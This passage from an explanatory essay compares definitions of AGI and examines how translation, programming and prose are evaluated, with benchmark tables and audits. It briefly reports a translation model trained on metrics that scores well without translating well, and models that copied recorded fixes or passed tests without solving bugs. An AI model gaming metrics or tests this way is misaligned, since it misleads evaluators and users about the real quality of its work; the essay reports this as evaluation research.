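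The new scale gains this detail by dropping the requirement for a minimum level of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and describes the earlier one as grading minimum performance and the new one as grading the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of "mastery" and of operating "successfully", but they don't specify a percentile or a comparison group. As a result, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade for generality, even though the second is a much better system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do rate it higher on their other three dimensions, which are autonomy, power to affect its surroundings, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. They never meant the generality scale to measure quality by itself. But someone who used only that scale would rank a handyman with eight trades above one with two, regardless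 of how well each did the work.

Applying G.4 also requires deciding how to count domains, because a system must handle the majority of them to reach that level. For example, writing could count as one domain, or legal drafting, advertising and poetry could count as three.

Morris and colleagues set a minimum level of performance and ask whether a model reaches it on a large number of tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the number of tasks without specifying the minimum. One could combine the schemes by counting the tasks on which a model reaches a chosen minimum, then raising the minimum and counting again, as one can with GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

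### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the grid lacks. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus. The paper defines an AGI as a system whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues make their definition specific by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones that existing tests can isolate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the kinds of questions psychologists ask people.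 A system that solves every question scores 100%.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
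| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Its scores for three abilities did not change. Neither model earned anything for avoiding hallucinations, so each model's 4% for retrieval comes entirely from fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil. In the speed tests, both scored points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic but none on the other seven.

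The zero for memory storage is the most striking result. The tests ask the model to recall things from the day before, such as the name of a person it met or the ending of a draft novel the user showed it. Hendrycks and colleagues liken the deficit to amnesia, since the model has to learn its context again in every interaction. Users get round this by putting whole documents or codebases into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also count the use of search engines as a contortion, because it can hide a model's inability to recall facts reliably.

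The required level of quality for writing is low. One sample task is to write a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for writing. The ceiling is deliberately low because the definition is meant to describe an educated adult, so the score does not measure excellence above that level. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's impressive results on research-level problems would not earn a higher score.

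The scores compare models with people only loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree is not enough. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes 100% to be "the human level", an easy mistake. Few adults would get full marks for calculus, music and drawing, and the table gives no scores for people.

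Choosing the ten abilities also took some judgement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a psychologists' list of sixteen, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the physical abilities and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which the older theory treats as one ability. If they had kept long-term memory as one ability and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. A later section covers the dispute over averaging the scores.

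The definition lists tasks to be solved but does not fix the questions used to test them. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but it also means two careful graders may reach different totals.

Few people seem to have taken up the invitation, and as far as I can tell, nobody has published a new score for more than a year. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model* takes its figures for a frontier model from the same 2025 table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that mostly ordinary research and engineering would close the gap. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and says that newer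 models have made him more confident.

### A profile in place of a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the subject with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Morris again co-wrote. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) think earlier proposals leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They mention the ten abilities above and the work of François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence is based on learning new skills.

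Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it separately. GPT-5 lacked 43 points under the previous definition, seven of them for speed.

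The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that they can't have appeared in the system's training data, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile, and the testers don't add them into a single score.

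Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles:

- In the first, the system falls below the human median on one or more faculties. It has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- The second system is above the median on all ten, so it is likely to do well in many real-world settings.
- The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample. The accompanying figure draws this system above the best person in the sample on every faculty, which a footnote describes as a somewhat stronger test.

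The second profile sounds like a description of an average person, but most people would not have it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they rose and fell in perfect step, it would be half. Human abilities lie somewhere between. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each score then behaves like the difference between a separate random draw for that faculty and one draw that all ten share:

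score on faculty i = (zᵢ − z₀) / √2

All ten scores are above the median only when z₀ is the lowest of the eleven draws, which happens one time in eleven. So about 9% of people would have the second profile.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system with the second profile matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but it need not be the same half each time. Under the same assumptions, a system barely above every median would beat only about one person in eleven at everything. The profile is still a stricter standard than "as good as a typical adult", though not a bad one, because a general assistant arguably should be free of the gaps that individual people get round by asking a colleague.

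The paper doesn't include any real systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks could support a profile, because the benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many are public. In the post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to build the missing tests.

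The two lists of ten also differ in how they treat tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this has an awkward consequence: improving a model's harness would make it count as more intelligent, much as if a person counted as more intelligent when given a calculator. They also concede that a history test no longer measures memory if the system can use a search engine.

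The score of zero for memory storage may depend on this choice. If a harness keeps a file of notes from one conversation to the next, a good enough file might count as memory for Burnell and colleagues, who take no position on how a system remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it another contortion. Both positions are defensible, and the difference matters little to a user who only wants the model to remember last week's instructions.

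### Eight tasks out of ten

In 2022, Gary Marcus proposed five concrete tasks as a test for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reviewed the list and replied that failing some of these tasks might show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing them would show that it is.

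At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list left out the kitchen task but included versions of the other four. Three of the six new tasks were writing short biographies without inventing facts, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The other three set a much higher standard, requiring books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

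This rule states the share of tasks that a system must pass, which Morris and colleagues had declined to do. It is also harsher than "eight out of ten" suggests, because only seven of the tasks are ordinary. A system that does all seven perfectly still fails unless it also does prize-worthy work in literature, film or science. Some tasks compare the system with ordinary cinema-goers and others with Nobel laureates. I doubt that any living person could do eight of the ten. The rule is reasonable for a bet about how far AI will get, but it is a poor minimum for general intelligence, since it would exclude everybody we know to have it.

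The tasks are at least very different from one another, so it is hard to pass them by training for a single type of test. Each also resembles something people want done, unlike a card-sorting test.

### A legal definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting how they trained them. Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The definition requires both breadth and quality, but the lawmakers did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, how well a model must perform them to count as competent, or which group of people it should be compared with.

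The EU AI Act gives one hint about the required level in its preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by methods such as predicting text, should count as general and competent. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would apparently qualify despite its poor results on most tasks.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that use a different proxy, the amount of computation used in training. As a rule of thumb, a model meets the definition if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech can fall outside the definition however much computation its training took.

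A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold. GPT-2 would have needed about 11 trillion tokens to reach it, far more than its eight million web pages could have held. A threshold that includes GPT-3 but not GPT-2 is more sensible than the one in the preamble.

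The amount of computation used to train a model measures neither breadth nor quality. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in both, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less. But a company knows the amount, or can estimate it, before it knows what the finished model can do. Because everyone can apply it in advance, this crude test is probably better for deciding who has to file paperwork than a careful test that nobody can run.

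### Where GPT-5 stands

| Definition | Tasks that count | Standard | Compared with | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most non-physical tasks, no list | 50th percentile | Adults with the skill | Open to dispute |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, G.3 | Several different domains | "Successfully" | Nobody | Passes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | Full marks | A highly proficient educated adult | Fails, at 57% |
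| Burnell and colleagues, second profile | Ten faculties | Above the median on all | Adults with upper secondary education | Untested, would probably fail |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten named tasks | Any eight | Ordinary people to Nobel laureates | Would need prize-worthy work |
| EU AI Act | A wide range of distinct tasks | "Competently" | Nobody | Passes |

Two of these entries are inferences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not grade GPT-5, but they gave G.3 to the much weaker ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-5, but it very likely used at least as much as for GPT-3.

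GPT-5 meets the definitions that set no numerical minimum. Its result under the others depends largely on how they treat a severe weakness. Poor memory alone might make GPT-5 fail the second profile, since one faculty below the median is enough to fail. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, poor memory lowers its score by ten points out of a hundred. Under Morris and colleagues' "most tasks" standard, it might not count against GPT-5 at all, unless they required tests of learning new skills, which they considered doing.

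The definitions would also respond differently to improvements. If OpenAI made GPT-5 perfect at storing new long-term memories and changed nothing else, its total would rise to 67%, it might move up to the second profile, and its legal status would stay the same. If OpenAI instead made it a Nobel-calibre mathematician, its total would stay at 57% and its memory would still be poor, but it might well have met the hardest condition of Marcus and Brundage's bet.

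## Translation, programming and essay writing judged separately

All of these definitions assume that somebody can tell how well a system does a task. The methods for judging translation, programming and essay writing are quite different. Bilingual readers rate translations, automated tests check programs, and readers of prose usually say which of two passages they prefer. Models have done impressively well by each method, but each leaves out things that a customer would care about.

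### How people rate a translation

The main yearly comparison of translation systems takes place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began as a workshop in 2006. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round, in which teams entered 36 systems. The organisers added 24 more, mostly general language models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they simply asked to translate each document.

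The organisers deliberately chose hard texts. For translation out of English they collected opinion articles, social-media threads, automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and two chapters of an amateur story. They preferred recent texts, which the systems were less likely to have trained on. They then ran a program that predicts how well machines will translate a text, and kept the articles, threads and transcripts with the lowest predicted scores.

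People rated the translations in 16 language pairs, using a method called Error Span Annotation for most of them. The rater compares the translation with the original, highlights each error and labels it minor or major, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score less impressionistic. For two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also sorted each error into a category, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

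Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The raters also scored human translations, which the organisers had paid agencies to produce for 15 of the pairs. Gemini matched or beat the human translation in ten of those 15, and the human translation was in the top group in only six. This is a remarkable result, although the agencies' translations were ordinary commissioned work and did not get the checking that a published novel or a sworn translation gets.

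Here are the average ratings for ten of the pairs:

| Translation | Best system | Tenth-best system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 72.6 | 92.6 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
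| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 51.7 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 39.9 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 3.7 | 78.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 2.8 | 9.6 |

Comparing numbers within a row is safer than comparing them between rows, because each language had its own raters. The best translations into Italian averaged 79.4, compared with 94.9 for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The web has far more Italian than Bhojpuri, so Gemini is unlikely to write Bhojpuri better, and the Italian raters were probably stricter.

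The gap between the best system and a middling one varies widely by language. The tenth-best system is 6.5 points behind the best in Czech to Ukrainian and almost 38 points behind in Icelandic. Only a handful of systems come anywhere near a professional translator in Estonian and Icelandic, which have few speakers and relatively little text online. Claude 4 averaged 90.0 in Serbian but 47.8 in Icelandic. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model specialised for translation, averaged 88.2 in Chinese and 1.7 in Bhojpuri, so testing it only on Chinese would not have revealed how badly it does in Bhojpuri.

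### Two odd results

Scores for Egyptian Arabic were very low, with several systems averaging below 4, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers and textbooks, instead of the Egyptian variety the task called for. The three raters agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 on a shared set of passages. An educated Egyptian could presumably read much of this output, so the scores seem to reflect the wrong choice of variety more than bad translation, although a client who had asked for Egyptian dialogue would be right to reject it.

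The results for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, are harder to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation averaged only 9.6, so either the agency did terrible work or something went wrong with the rating. The four raters' scores on the shared passages had a correlation of just 0.17. Gemini's lead of 0.2 points over the human translation is therefore not evidence of skill in Maasai. For some languages, it is hard even to measure how good a system is.

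Raters also agreed poorly for Chinese (0.23) and Japanese (0.28), but there the reason is probably that most of the translations were good. When most translations are good, the differences between them are small and raters' personal habits account for more of the variation in scores, which makes quality harder to measure. For example, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated a sample of output from eight systems using a more discriminating procedure. The original WMT ratings of that sample had left seven of the eight systems in one group, with no statistically reliable difference between them, while the new procedure separated the eight into seven groups. The order of the systems also changed, so it is not safe to say which of the top systems is best.

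### What the raters overlook

Translation scores also varied with the kind of text. In most languages, transcripts of speech got the lowest scores, probably because the transcription software had introduced errors. Fiction, surprisingly, got the highest. The best system for English to Chinese averaged 98.3 on fiction and 83.7 on speech.

These results don't show that machines have mastered literary translation. The organisers had too few stories to pick out the hardest, so the fiction was probably easier than the rest. More importantly, raters who look for errors will give a high score to a paragraph with none, even if it has lost the author's voice, so a flat but correct translation of a comic novel could score very well.

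A researcher with translation experience tried to correct for this by rating 40 of the Serbian documents again, marking both errors and "rewards", which are passages that depart from the wording of the original, keep its meaning and sound completely natural. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the table, had the highest share of rewarded words, at 5.7%. The human translation had about 4.2%, Gemini about 3.5%, and most of the other systems around 1% or less. GemTrans also had errors in 9.6% of its words, many of them grammatical. The most idiomatic system was therefore far from the most correct, and the official score mostly measures correctness.

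The same researcher found problems in the official Serbian ratings. Some raters had left obviously wrong or non-existent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some systems had used Serbian's Latin alphabet where the task called for Cyrillic, and raters penalized this inconsistently, lowering their scores to anywhere from 90 to 10. In the second rating, Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, but Claude 4 did notably worse than before.

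Raters may also pay little attention to whether a document is coherent. WMT shows them whole documents so that they can notice, for example, a character whose name changes spelling between paragraphs. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ratings of coherent documents with ratings of incoherent ones. Eight of the ten systems kept the same rank or moved by one place. Perhaps the systems don't differ much in coherence. But if raters can't reward coherence, improving it will do little to raise a system's rank.

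### Automatic scores and the systems that train on them

Human raters are expensive, so developers mostly use automatic scores, called metrics. Some metrics compare a translation with a human one, called the reference. Others use only the original and the translation, and a third kind uses a language model as the judge. WMT combined five such metrics into one ranking and used it to choose which systems people would rate, about 18 per language pair, so human raters might never have seen a system that the metrics undervalued.

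Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. People ranked it much lower in several, including around tenth in Japanese. In Egyptian Arabic, where it came first on the metrics, people gave it 3.2 out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1 77.0, though it was well behind on the metrics. This is probably because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used two metrics of the same kinds as rewards in training, so the model learned to produce translations that get high scores on those metrics but aren't always good. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own drafts.

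The 2026 round put more weight on small languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new target languages including Kazakh, Belarusian, Armenian, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Ten of the language pairs had no human reference translation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build substitutes by having seven models translate every document and using metrics to select the best translation.

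The metrics sometimes picked fluent text in the wrong language. Of the 198 winning documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The team's language detector flagged 154 of all 3,277 documents, though nine of those flags were wrong because it mistook Indonesian for Malay. None of the three metrics checks whether the text is in the language the client asked for. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language solved the problem.

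Kanojia and colleagues also checked the metrics against the human ratings from 2025. The best metric agreed with people about which of two translations of the same passage was better 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The metrics are good at telling usable translations from broken ones, but much worse at ranking the usable ones. In the 2026 human ratings, the substitutes scored as well as the strongest systems where the method had kept a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points lower where it had kept something else.

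Metrics that use a reference depend on its quality. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine systems with sound references and then with deliberately damaged ones. Most kinds of damage had little effect, but swapping the names in the references made two common metrics reverse the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

What counts as a good reference translation is also becoming harder to define. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic error-finder that ranked the 2026 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Perhaps people working from scratch now translate worse than many machines, or perhaps the error-finder, itself a machine, favours machine-like wording in its scoring. Only human ratings can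 show which explanation is right, but the second should be taken seriously given what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT.

### Hidden tests for programs

Judging a program looks easier, because one can run it. The best-known benchmark that judges programs by running them is SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects.

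Suppose users of a calendar program complain that it rejects 29 February in leap years. A volunteer fixes the code and adds tests, including one that checks that the program accepts that date. To turn this into a benchmark task, researchers give the model the complaint and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. The benchmark software then applies the model's proposed changes and runs the tests. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. The model's score is the percentage of the 500 tasks on which its changes meet both conditions.

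SWE-bench scores rose quickly. In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the original, larger benchmark. On the Verified version, the record later went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed this apparent slowdown near the top of the scale largely to the benchmark itself, which it stopped using.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. Some tests rejected solutions that worked. A test might, for example, insist on a particular name for a new function that the complaint never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a model that repaired every bug properly would score

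(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The real limit is uncertain, because a model can pass some faulty tasks by luck, and tasks outside the audit may also be faulty. Still, a record of 80.9% was already close to it. A model could score higher by remembering the original repairs, which are all public, and OpenAI concluded that contamination was increasingly affecting the scores. The score alone therefore wouldn't show whether a rise from 80% to 90% came from better programming or better memory.

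OpenAI recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks come from real projects, whose tests and issue reports can be too strict, too vague or misleading when taken out of context. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history instead of fixing the bug themselves.

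OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent review of the whole benchmark and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This may be lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because a task can be faulty without being unsolvable. On either estimate, small differences between models on the benchmark mean very little.

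### Whether a project would accept the fix

These audits mostly looked for good solutions that fail the tests. It is also common for bad solutions to pass, because tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought of testing.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers, who look after projects and decide what goes into them, reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for three of the SWE-bench projects. They said whether they would accept each one or ask for changes, and gave the main reason for any changes, which could be that the fix didn't work, that it broke something else, or that the code was poor.

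The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score. About half of the proposals that passed the tests would not have gone into the project as they stood. The Decoder reports that maintainers rejected many of them because they didn't fix the underlying problem, even though they passed all the tests.

Maintainers are inconsistent too and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. If they approved 70% of those, an AI system with a 35% approval rate would be scored at 50% of the human standard. Even after this adjustment, the AI systems reached only about half of what their benchmark scores suggested.

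This is good evidence that passing the tests overstates the quality of the work, but weaker evidence about how useful the systems are. The panel had only four people, and their decisions were hypothetical. In a real project, a contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, and a model can do that too. Newer models may also do better, but the study suggests, on weaker evidence, that the maintainers' ratings may be improving more slowly than the test scores.

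### Prose and readers' preferences

Unlike a program, an essay can't be tested by running it. A teacher can instead mark it against a list of criteria, or readers can compare it with another text without knowing who wrote either. Blind comparison matters a lot because people may judge a passage differently once they learn that a machine wrote it.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) is a strong recent test of this kind for literary prose. It compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human writers who had trained for a master of fine arts (MFA), the usual creative writing degree in the United States. The writers and the AI systems imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated members of the public then saw pairs of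 excerpts without labels and judged which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

The researchers first generated the AI excerpts by giving models instructions and examples in the prompt, as an ordinary user might. Expert readers clearly preferred the human writers' work to these excerpts, while general readers judged the excerpts less harshly. The researchers then fine-tuned a model for each author by training it further on that author's books. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the human writers' work, general readers by a wider margin.

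The writers in the study were skilled, and a fine-tuned model seems able to beat professionals at short imitations. But this is a narrow task. Professional writers don't normally imitate somebody else, and they might have done better in their own voice. A 450-word excerpt also doesn't need a plot that holds up for 300 pages.

An essay should also make a case, use evidence honestly and perhaps change the reader's mind, but the comparison did not assess any of these. A pleasant style may even make readers less inclined to check the facts. A reader who compares two essays on the causes of the First World War might well choose the one with the better opening, even if its history is less accurate.

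Comparing two passages can't reveal whether a model always writes in the same way. Two readers may each enjoy an opening about the smell of rain without knowing that the model began fifty other pieces the same way. A teacher or magazine editor who read many of the model's pieces would notice the repetition.

AI-detection software gives an indirect hint of how similar models' writing is. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, it flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting. The models were supposed to be imitating 50 very different authors, so they must have left some common traces in nearly everything they wrote. After fine-tuning, the software flagged only 3%, so the traces don't seem to be an unavoidable result of predicting text. They may come partly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which rewards one agreeable manner for all purposes. A low detection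 rate doesn't prove variety, though, because a model that has learned one novelist's habits could repeat those just as often.

The result is weak evidence of breadth, because the winning excerpts came from models that each had extra training on a single author. The experts disliked the excerpts from the general assistant, which can also translate and program.

### Three meanings of "90%"

Suppose a company advertises a score of 90% for its model in all three fields. In programming, this means nine out of ten proposed fixes passed the hidden tests. If METR's finding carried over, only four or five of those nine would satisfy a maintainer on the first attempt.

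A translation system can average 90 if raters give it 90 on each of ten paragraphs, or if they give it 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth. The difference matters a great deal to a hospital that needs its discharge instructions in Ukrainian. Kocmi and colleagues published the spread of ratings as well as the averages. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the best single system often scored below 90.

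For prose, 90% would be the share of comparisons that the model won, which depends on the opponent. A common way to model such contests gives each writer a strength. If the model has strength a and its opponent has strength b, then

chance that the model wins = a / (a + b)

Under this formula, a model that wins 90% of the time against a group of students is nine times as strong as they are. With the same prose, it would win 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%, of the time against professionals three times as strong as the students, and only a third of the time against a writer eighteen times as strong as the students. The formula also assumes that all readers share one ranking, which is doubtful for literature. If half of them love plain prose and the other half love ornate prose, a plain writer and an ornate writer will each win 50% of the time, the same result as for two writers nobody can tell apart.

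Human professionals also score differently on the three scales. The human translation from Czech to German averaged 82.8, so 90 would be better than professional work. On SWE-bench, the original human fixes pass all the tests because the benchmark's makers chose the tests to fit them, so 90% is below the human standard. In a blind comparison of essays, a score of 50% means parity with the human writers.

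This makes it unwise to average the three figures, or even to say that a model is better at programming than at translation because one number is higher. Whether a competent client would accept the work is a more informative test. It can be applied in all three fields, but it requires paying competent clients to review the work.

### Many tasks under one name

How broad a model looks depends on how finely one divides the work. If the quality floor is "as good as the human translation" and a statistical tie counts as a pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro passes in 10 of 15 language pairs, or nine if one excludes the Maasai result. GPT-4.1 passes in six of the 14 pairs where people rated both it and a human translation. It passes from Czech to German but fails from English to Czech. If translation were treated as a single task, most people would count both systems as passing.

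Translation quality depends on the direction of translation, as it did for GPT-3, and on the subject and register. The European Union has 24 official languages, so there are 24 × 23 = 552 directions of translation. A developer could count these as one task or as 552, and then multiply by the number of subjects.

"Programming" is just as broad. Epoch AI points out that most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are simple repairs in a few well-known Python projects. Skill at these repairs is useful, but it is little evidence of how well a model can design a new system or understand a bank's private code, which no model has seen. Terminal-Bench, another popular benchmark, instead gives a model a command line and a job, such as setting up a server or getting an old program to run, and then checks the state of the machine afterwards. A programmer who is good at one of these jobs can usually do the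 others, but one would have to test whether the same is true of a model.

The word "writing" covers tasks that have little in common beyond producing sentences. A person may write excellent obituaries but terrible jokes. Writing includes both the paragraph about exercise in Hendrycks and colleagues' test and the literary imitations that the readers with MFA training rejected.

A model that can translate, program and write essays is not a narrow tool like a chess program. But it may not do the next translation, code repair or essay well, because the evidence for each ability may come from the easiest or best-known part of the field.

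Dividing the fields more finely would give a fairer picture, but it would also lengthen the list without adding much evidence of generality. Gemini's successes in translating English into Ukrainian and Serbian both depend on reading the same English texts, and the two target languages are related, so the second success adds less evidence than the first. Translating a news article and repairing a calendar program have much less in common, so doing both is better evidence of breadth than a dozen more language pairs would be.

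## What the scores on different benchmarks have in common

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to this pattern, not to the ability to do many things. Finding it in language models requires comparing many of them to see whether those that translate better also program better, since one model that does both well is not evidence of the pattern.

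A tendency for scores on different benchmarks to rise together is a property of a group of models, and it does not depend on how good the models are. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, point out that people at every level of ability show this pattern, so a group of mediocre models could show it too. The pattern matters because, if abilities rise together across models, a good score on one test is a reason to expect good scores on tests that nobody has run yet. Some researchers also see it as a sign of a common ability behind the scores, which is a much stronger claim.

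### How much a single number can summarise

The correlation between two tests is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if there is no such tendency, and negative if one score tends to fall as the other rises. A correlation matrix lists the correlations for every pair of tests. This one covers three of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's study:

| | School maths | US history | Missing words |
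|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| US history | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Missing words | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1 |

The missing-word test gives a model a sentence with a gap and two ways to fill it, only one of which makes sense.

To see how much the three tests have in common, first rescale each one so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how spread out the scores are). The total variance is then 3. Now replace the three scores with a single score, by adding them and dividing by √3. Dividing by √3 ensures that unrelated tests would give the new score a variance of 1, no more than a single test has. With the correlations above, its variance is

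(3 + 2 × (0.67 + 0.69 + 0.89)) / 3 = 2.5

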